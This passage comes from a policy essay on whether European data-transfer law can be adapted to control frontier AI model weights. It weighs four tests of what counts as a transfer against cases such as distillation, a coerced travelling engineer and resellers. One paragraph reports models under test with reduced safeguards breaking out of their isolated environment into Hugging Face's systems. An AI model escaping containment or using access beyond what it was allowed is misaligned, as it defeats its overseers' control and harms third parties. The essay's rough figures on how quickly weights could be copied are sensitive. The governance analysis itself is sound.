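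Distillation is harder to classify because the distiller receives almost none of the original weights but can end up with much of the model's skill. For example, DeepSeek's small distilled model scored about 90% as high as R1 on a mathematics competition. Harvard Law Review's comparison with object code suggests that the mere possibility of laborious extraction should not make every use count as a release.

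Data protection lawyers have faced a similar problem. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) describes companies that had become reluctant to trade personal data and instead traded or rented out models trained on it, which passed on the value with fewer regulatory concerns. The paper argues that such models might be personal data if attackers can recover people's details from them. Distillation is different because nobody can recover the teacher model's weights from the student. The European rule covers personal data, not everything of value derived from it, so it gives little support for counting distillation as a transfer.

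A supporter could answer that weights matter only for what they can do, so losing nine-tenths of the ability is nearly as bad as losing the file. That is reasonable, but it means the rule would protect the ability rather than the weights. The number of exchanges would also matter, because 28.8 million of them might reproduce much of a model, which a single question cannot do.

For ordinary chat, the comparison with personal data mostly does not hold. According to *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), a regulated company that uses a supplier's hosted model has no access to the weights, the details of the design or the numbers the model computes internally as it runs. The company also cannot repair the model, and the supplier may change the version it serves. By contrast, the owner of a customer record cannot alter what a reader has already learned from it.

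One can rescue the premise by saying that use is what needs protection. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a hosted model sends "access to capability rather than possession of technology" across borders, and thinks that the most strategically important risks come from use. If that is right, a government has a good reason to control some uses, but the reason does not come from the personal-data rule. Chapter V of the GDPR exists because data can lose legal protection when someone in another country receives them. A model that helps with a cyberattack is about as dangerous whether the attacker is in the developer's country or abroad.

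In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment, when the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, blame the decision to turn off safeguards and the inadequate isolation. No foreign customer had to log in for this to happen, so a rule about transfers would not have prevented it.

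Kim would count more kinds of use as transfers. Kim argues that an engineer abroad who repeatedly calls functions for training, fine-tuning or identifying targets on a model in an American data centre may acquire a significant capability without receiving any technical documents. The argument is most convincing for training on rented chips, because the customer can often download the result. It is less convincing for identifying targets, because the engineer loses that ability when the host closes the account, though an army may have done a lot of damage by then.

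Existing AI law often ignores these differences. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) observes that the EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models with systemic risk but does not specify how the kind of access might affect that risk. A law that distinguished copying from use would therefore add a distinction that existing law often lacks, whether or not it used the word "transfer".

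### Can the exporter judge the country and close the gaps?

European exporters of personal data already have to list who has access from abroad and carry out a transfer impact assessment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this assessment the practitioner's central task. A frontier developer should find it easier than most companies to list who has access, because few people abroad should be able to reach its weights.

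Judging the country is the weak part of the argument, because weights have no equivalent of the European privacy standard, and companies misjudge countries even when they have that standard to apply. Freshfields reports that regulators have become stricter, citing the TikTok fine and a decision by the European Data Protection Supervisor to block transfers to India. That decision concerned personal data, so it does not settle whether weights would be safe from the authorities in Bengaluru. Freshfields nonetheless advises companies not to try to rule out every hypothetical risk of government access, which it considers unworkable.

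Governments that want to copy the procedure should also consider how well it has worked for the EU. FPF's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* warns that the GDPR's transfer rules face problems, partly caused by Europe itself, that may reduce the rules' influence abroad.

Closing the gaps is easier than judging the country, because an engineer can do most server maintenance without being able to read or copy the weights. This premise requires both tasks. The exporter is therefore well placed to close the gaps, but officials would be better at judging the country.

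### Do later penalties deter?

The best argument that they do is that a developer already wants to keep its weights secret, so the fine only has to add to that motive. A company that lets someone see its customers' data mostly harms the customers, but a developer that loses its weights loses one of its most valuable assets.

That motive is weaker than it looks, because the developer bears only part of the harm. If a thief uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer and the developer may never hear about it. The fine may not make up the difference. Suppose that a regulator can fine a developer €500 million, has a one in ten chance of discovering the breach, and collects the money five years later. With interest at 8 per cent a year, the threat is worth this much to the developer today:

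0.1 × €500 million ÷ 1.08<sup>5</sup> ≈ €34 million

A developer that expected to save more than €34 million by carelessly giving foreign staff access would have a financial reason to take the risk, leaving aside its reputation and the value of the weights. Brockmann adds that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters, and a penalty cannot deter someone who does not know the rule applies. Frontier developers have enough lawyers to avoid that mistake, but a small contractor might not.

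A legislature could raise the fine, make executives personally liable or give inspectors access to the logs. These measures would improve deterrence but would not recover a copied file, so this premise is the least convincing one for weights.

### Four tests and eight cases

If the European definition is worth borrowing at all, lawmakers still have to decide which version of it to use. There are at least four candidates:

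- **Recipient test:** the owner makes the model available to a separate organisation or person in another country. This is the closest to the EDPB's test.
- **Copy test:** the owner gives someone access that lets them read or copy the weights from another country.
- **Capability test:** the owner gives someone in another country the use of the model's abilities.
- **Volume test:** a recipient on a government list uses the model above a set volume.

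Under the copy test, a manager who can create a new account for herself should count as having access, unless a colleague in the developer's own country has to approve the account. The test also needs a time limit, because even a very slow connection could eventually carry out the whole file. BIS's withdrawn security conditions used six months. If a thief can compress a trillion weights to half a byte each, the file contains 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and copying it would take longer than six months only if the connection stayed below about 250 kilobits a second.

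That limit has to apply to the whole team. Twelve engineers with 100 kilobits a second each could together copy the compressed file in under six weeks, even though each account would be well below the limit.

For the volume test, Kim proposes a "compute quota", a limit on how much AI computing power an organisation uses over a period. Kim compares an organisation that runs 100 chips for two days with one that runs the same chips nearly every day for six months. Both have the same hardware, but the second can train and improve large models. For hosted models, a government might instead set the limit at a million exchanges a month across all the accounts a company controls.

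The results below assume a European developer. The contractor and the subsidiary's staff work in Bengaluru with accounts that can read the weights, and the travelling employee has a similar account. India is not on the government's list, but China is. A separate company runs the data centre with the sealed weights. The distiller is a Chinese company that buys access from resellers in Singapore. The safety institute belongs to a friendly government and sends prompts to a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

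| Case | Recipient test | Copy test | Capability test | Volume test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign contractor with an administrator's login | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer | No transfer |
| The developer's own employee, travelling | No transfer | Transfer | Transfer | No transfer |
| Foreign subsidiary maintaining the servers | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer | No transfer |
| Sealed weights abroad, keys at home | Transfer | No transfer if the seal holds | No transfer until someone abroad can use the model | No transfer |
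| Foreign customer who fine-tunes through an API | Unclear | No transfer | Transfer | Transfer only for a listed customer above the limit |
| Foreign customer who chats | Unclear | No transfer | Transfer | Almost never a transfer |
| Distillation through resellers | Unclear | No transfer | Transfer | Transfer above the limit, if the host can connect the accounts |
| Foreign safety institute testing a model | Unclear | Transfer only if it can reach the weights | Transfer | No transfer |

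The recipient test gives unclear results for customers because "available" can mean that they can use the model or that they can obtain it.

Three of the tests give the same result for the contractor and the subsidiary, where the chance of losing the whole model is high. The volume test misses both cases because neither recipient is on the list. Even if the contractor were listed, it would need only one successful copy to take the whole model, and making that copy might not involve using the model.

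### The travelling employee

Suppose one of the developer's senior engineers flies to a conference in a country whose intelligence service wants the model. She takes her laptop and keeps the login she uses in Frankfurt. On the first evening, two officials come to her hotel room and order her to log in. At 100 megabits a second, copying a trillion weights at one byte each takes about 22 hours, so they could have a full copy by the end of the second day.

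Under the EDPB's test, this trip involves no transfer, because the engineer is part of the developer and not a separate recipient. Handing the file to the officials would probably be a transfer under the same reasoning, but by then a transfer rule can no longer protect the file.

The exemption makes sense for personal data because the employer's general duties still apply. The EDPB adds that the Court of Justice's requirements for transfers are also relevant to other situations with similar risks. If a government adopted the transfer test for weights without similar general duties, the trip would be unregulated.

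There is still a case for exempting employees. Most business travellers never meet an intelligence officer, and a formal assessment before every trip would waste a lot of time. A dishonest engineer could also copy the weights without leaving Frankfurt. But travel adds the possibility that a foreign state will force an honest engineer to help, which is much the same risk that a transfer assessment is meant to examine. The developer can easily avoid this risk by turning off her access to the weights until she returns. Few people need to administer a frontier model while at a conference, whereas George, the travelling employee in the EDPB's example, needed remote access to finish a memo.

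American export control has a useful alternative in a BIS licence exception that covers technology for employees who are travelling or on temporary assignment abroad. The trip still counts as an export, but the employer does not have to apply for a licence if it takes sufficient precautions against unauthorised release, such as encryption, secure network connections and passwords, and if foreign employees receive only technology they are already authorised to have.

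A rule for weights could have the same structure with somewhat different conditions. Encryption and passwords protect against someone who steals the laptop, but not against an official who makes the engineer type the password. Requiring a colleague in Frankfurt to approve access would help more.

The exemption would also make the recipient test easy to avoid, because the developer could hire the Indian support firm's engineers as its own employees. The copy test gives the same result whoever employs them.

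### Sealed weights and foreign customers

The two tests disagree in the opposite direction when a foreign data centre holds sealed weights. The recipient test counts this as a transfer because the data centre's operator is a separate recipient, even if it cannot read the weights. The EDPB is similarly strict about encrypted backups, treating encryption as a safeguard for the transfer rather than a reason to find that none has happened. Under the copy test, the arrangement would not count as a transfer as long as the weights stayed sealed.

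Counting every sealed machine as a transfer discourages sealing, which protects weights well against ordinary administrators, but exempting them all relies on the hardware withstanding an intelligence agency that seizes it. A government could exempt arrangements that meet a published standard that covers physical attacks, and treat the rest as transfers.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more open arrangement. In its proposed partnership of allied states, users could reach a frontier model directly through an API, or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed organisation in each country, which would offer its own API. These organisations would be monitored to prevent copying and some dangerous kinds of fine-tuning, much as nuclear power plants are inspected to prevent anyone from diverting the fuel. The paper uses the word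 "transfer" only when the weights go to the licensed organisation. The copy test would also count only that step as a transfer, if the organisation could read the weights.

Fine-tuning shows a limit of the copy test. A customer abroad may train away some of a model's refusals without being able to copy its weights. The capability test would cover that customer, but would also cover a Portuguese insurer training the model on its claims forms. A better response is to inspect the training examples of both foreign and domestic customers, because an attacker in the developer's own city can upload the same ones.

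### Resellers and safety institutes

With distillation, it is hard to identify the recipient. Just Security considers who would be the exporter when someone in China prompts an American model to produce controlled technical data, and concludes that the most defensible answer is the company that built the system and gave the user access. A reseller complicates this, because the developer gives access to a company in Singapore, which passes it on to someone the developer has never heard of.

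The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests borrowing from its work on the spyware industry and regulating a network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors as one unit instead of company by company. Resellers and business customers would have to disclose their real owners at every level of the chain. The government would also track key people connected with restricted companies, since spyware founders and staff routinely reappear at new firms after the old ones attract attention. These measures would make the volume test more useful, because the limit only works if the host can count seemingly unrelated accounts together.

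It would do little about thousands of false identities, however. Kim proposes giving each account attributes such as nationality, employer and purpose, and automatically blocking any account that passes a limit. Automatic blocking is easy to build, but its reliability depends on the information customers provide.

A safety institute is in nearly the opposite position, since the host knows who it is and wants it to find dangerous abilities. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the institutes compared it with leading American models whose safeguards they had turned off, to measure the most each model could do. K3 never reached the most severe outcome in 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, while the best closed models reached it in about 20. The comparison would have been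 much less informative if the American models had refused the tests.

Under the capability test, the British testers' use of an American model from London would be a transfer, so they might need a licence to test whether the model is dangerous. The copy test would not apply to them unless they needed the weights. That seems right as far as theft is concerned, although the break-in at Hugging Face shows that testing a model without its usual safeguards carries its own risk. The developer and the institute should therefore specify in their agreement how the institute will isolate the model, whichever country the testers work in.

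### Clarity, cost, theft and evasion

The recipient test is clear about staff and companies, because regulators already have to decide who works for whom. How it applies to customers is unclear, and the burden on ordinary users depends on how a court interprets "available". If the word includes being able to use the model, every foreign subscriber could become the recipient of a transfer. The test also covers theft by a contractor but not by an employee, and a developer can avoid it by changing an employment contract.

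It also does not cover theft of the weights by a hacker, since the owner has not made anything available. The copy test has the same gap because it covers only access that the owner has given. Without that limit, undiscovered software flaws could make every developer an exporter. Either test therefore needs a separate duty to keep the weights secure.

The copy test otherwise works best against theft. It doesn't affect ordinary customers, apart from any delay while an engineer abroad waits for permission to fix a fault. Because the test depends on where someone logs in rather than on nationality, a French engineer in California could work with the weights as freely as an American colleague. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights that applied to foreign employees in the United States would make it very difficult for American developers to recruit the researchers they depend on.

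This test is harder to apply than it sounds, because inspectors have to check what each account can actually do. But they would examine a few dozen or a few hundred accounts instead of hundreds of millions.

The main fault of the capability test is that it covers nearly everything. Brockmann argues that export controls cannot include all transfers of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. The June 2026 order showed some of this disruption, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. According to CEPA, Aura Salla said in the European Parliament that Europe could not keep relying on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". A permanent rule with general licences for friendly countries would be less abrupt, but the same government could still withdraw those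 licences.

A rule that covers remote use is not even especially clear. IAPS notes that the June order did not specify which layer of the models it controlled, so Anthropic had to work out that it covered remote use. Such a rule is also easy to evade, because anyone can pay a person in the developer's country to query the model for them. Reddie adds that controlling use makes companies gatekeepers who must monitor customers and judge their intentions, which may conflict with the companies' commercial interests.

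The volume test burdens the public much less, since most people will never send a million prompts in a month and most companies will not be on the list. It does almost nothing to stop the theft of weights, but it helps against distillation, which the copy test does not address. A government could combine the two by requiring permission before anyone abroad gets an account that can copy the weights, and asking hosts to report or stop listed companies that use a model very heavily.

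Choosing the limit would be difficult. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June averaged about 19 million exchanges a month, far above a limit of one million. But the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have been below it, even if all of them came in one month. A limit low enough to cover them would also cover a Chinese-owned carmaker in Germany whose 1,000 programmers each sent 26 requests a working day, or about half a million a month.
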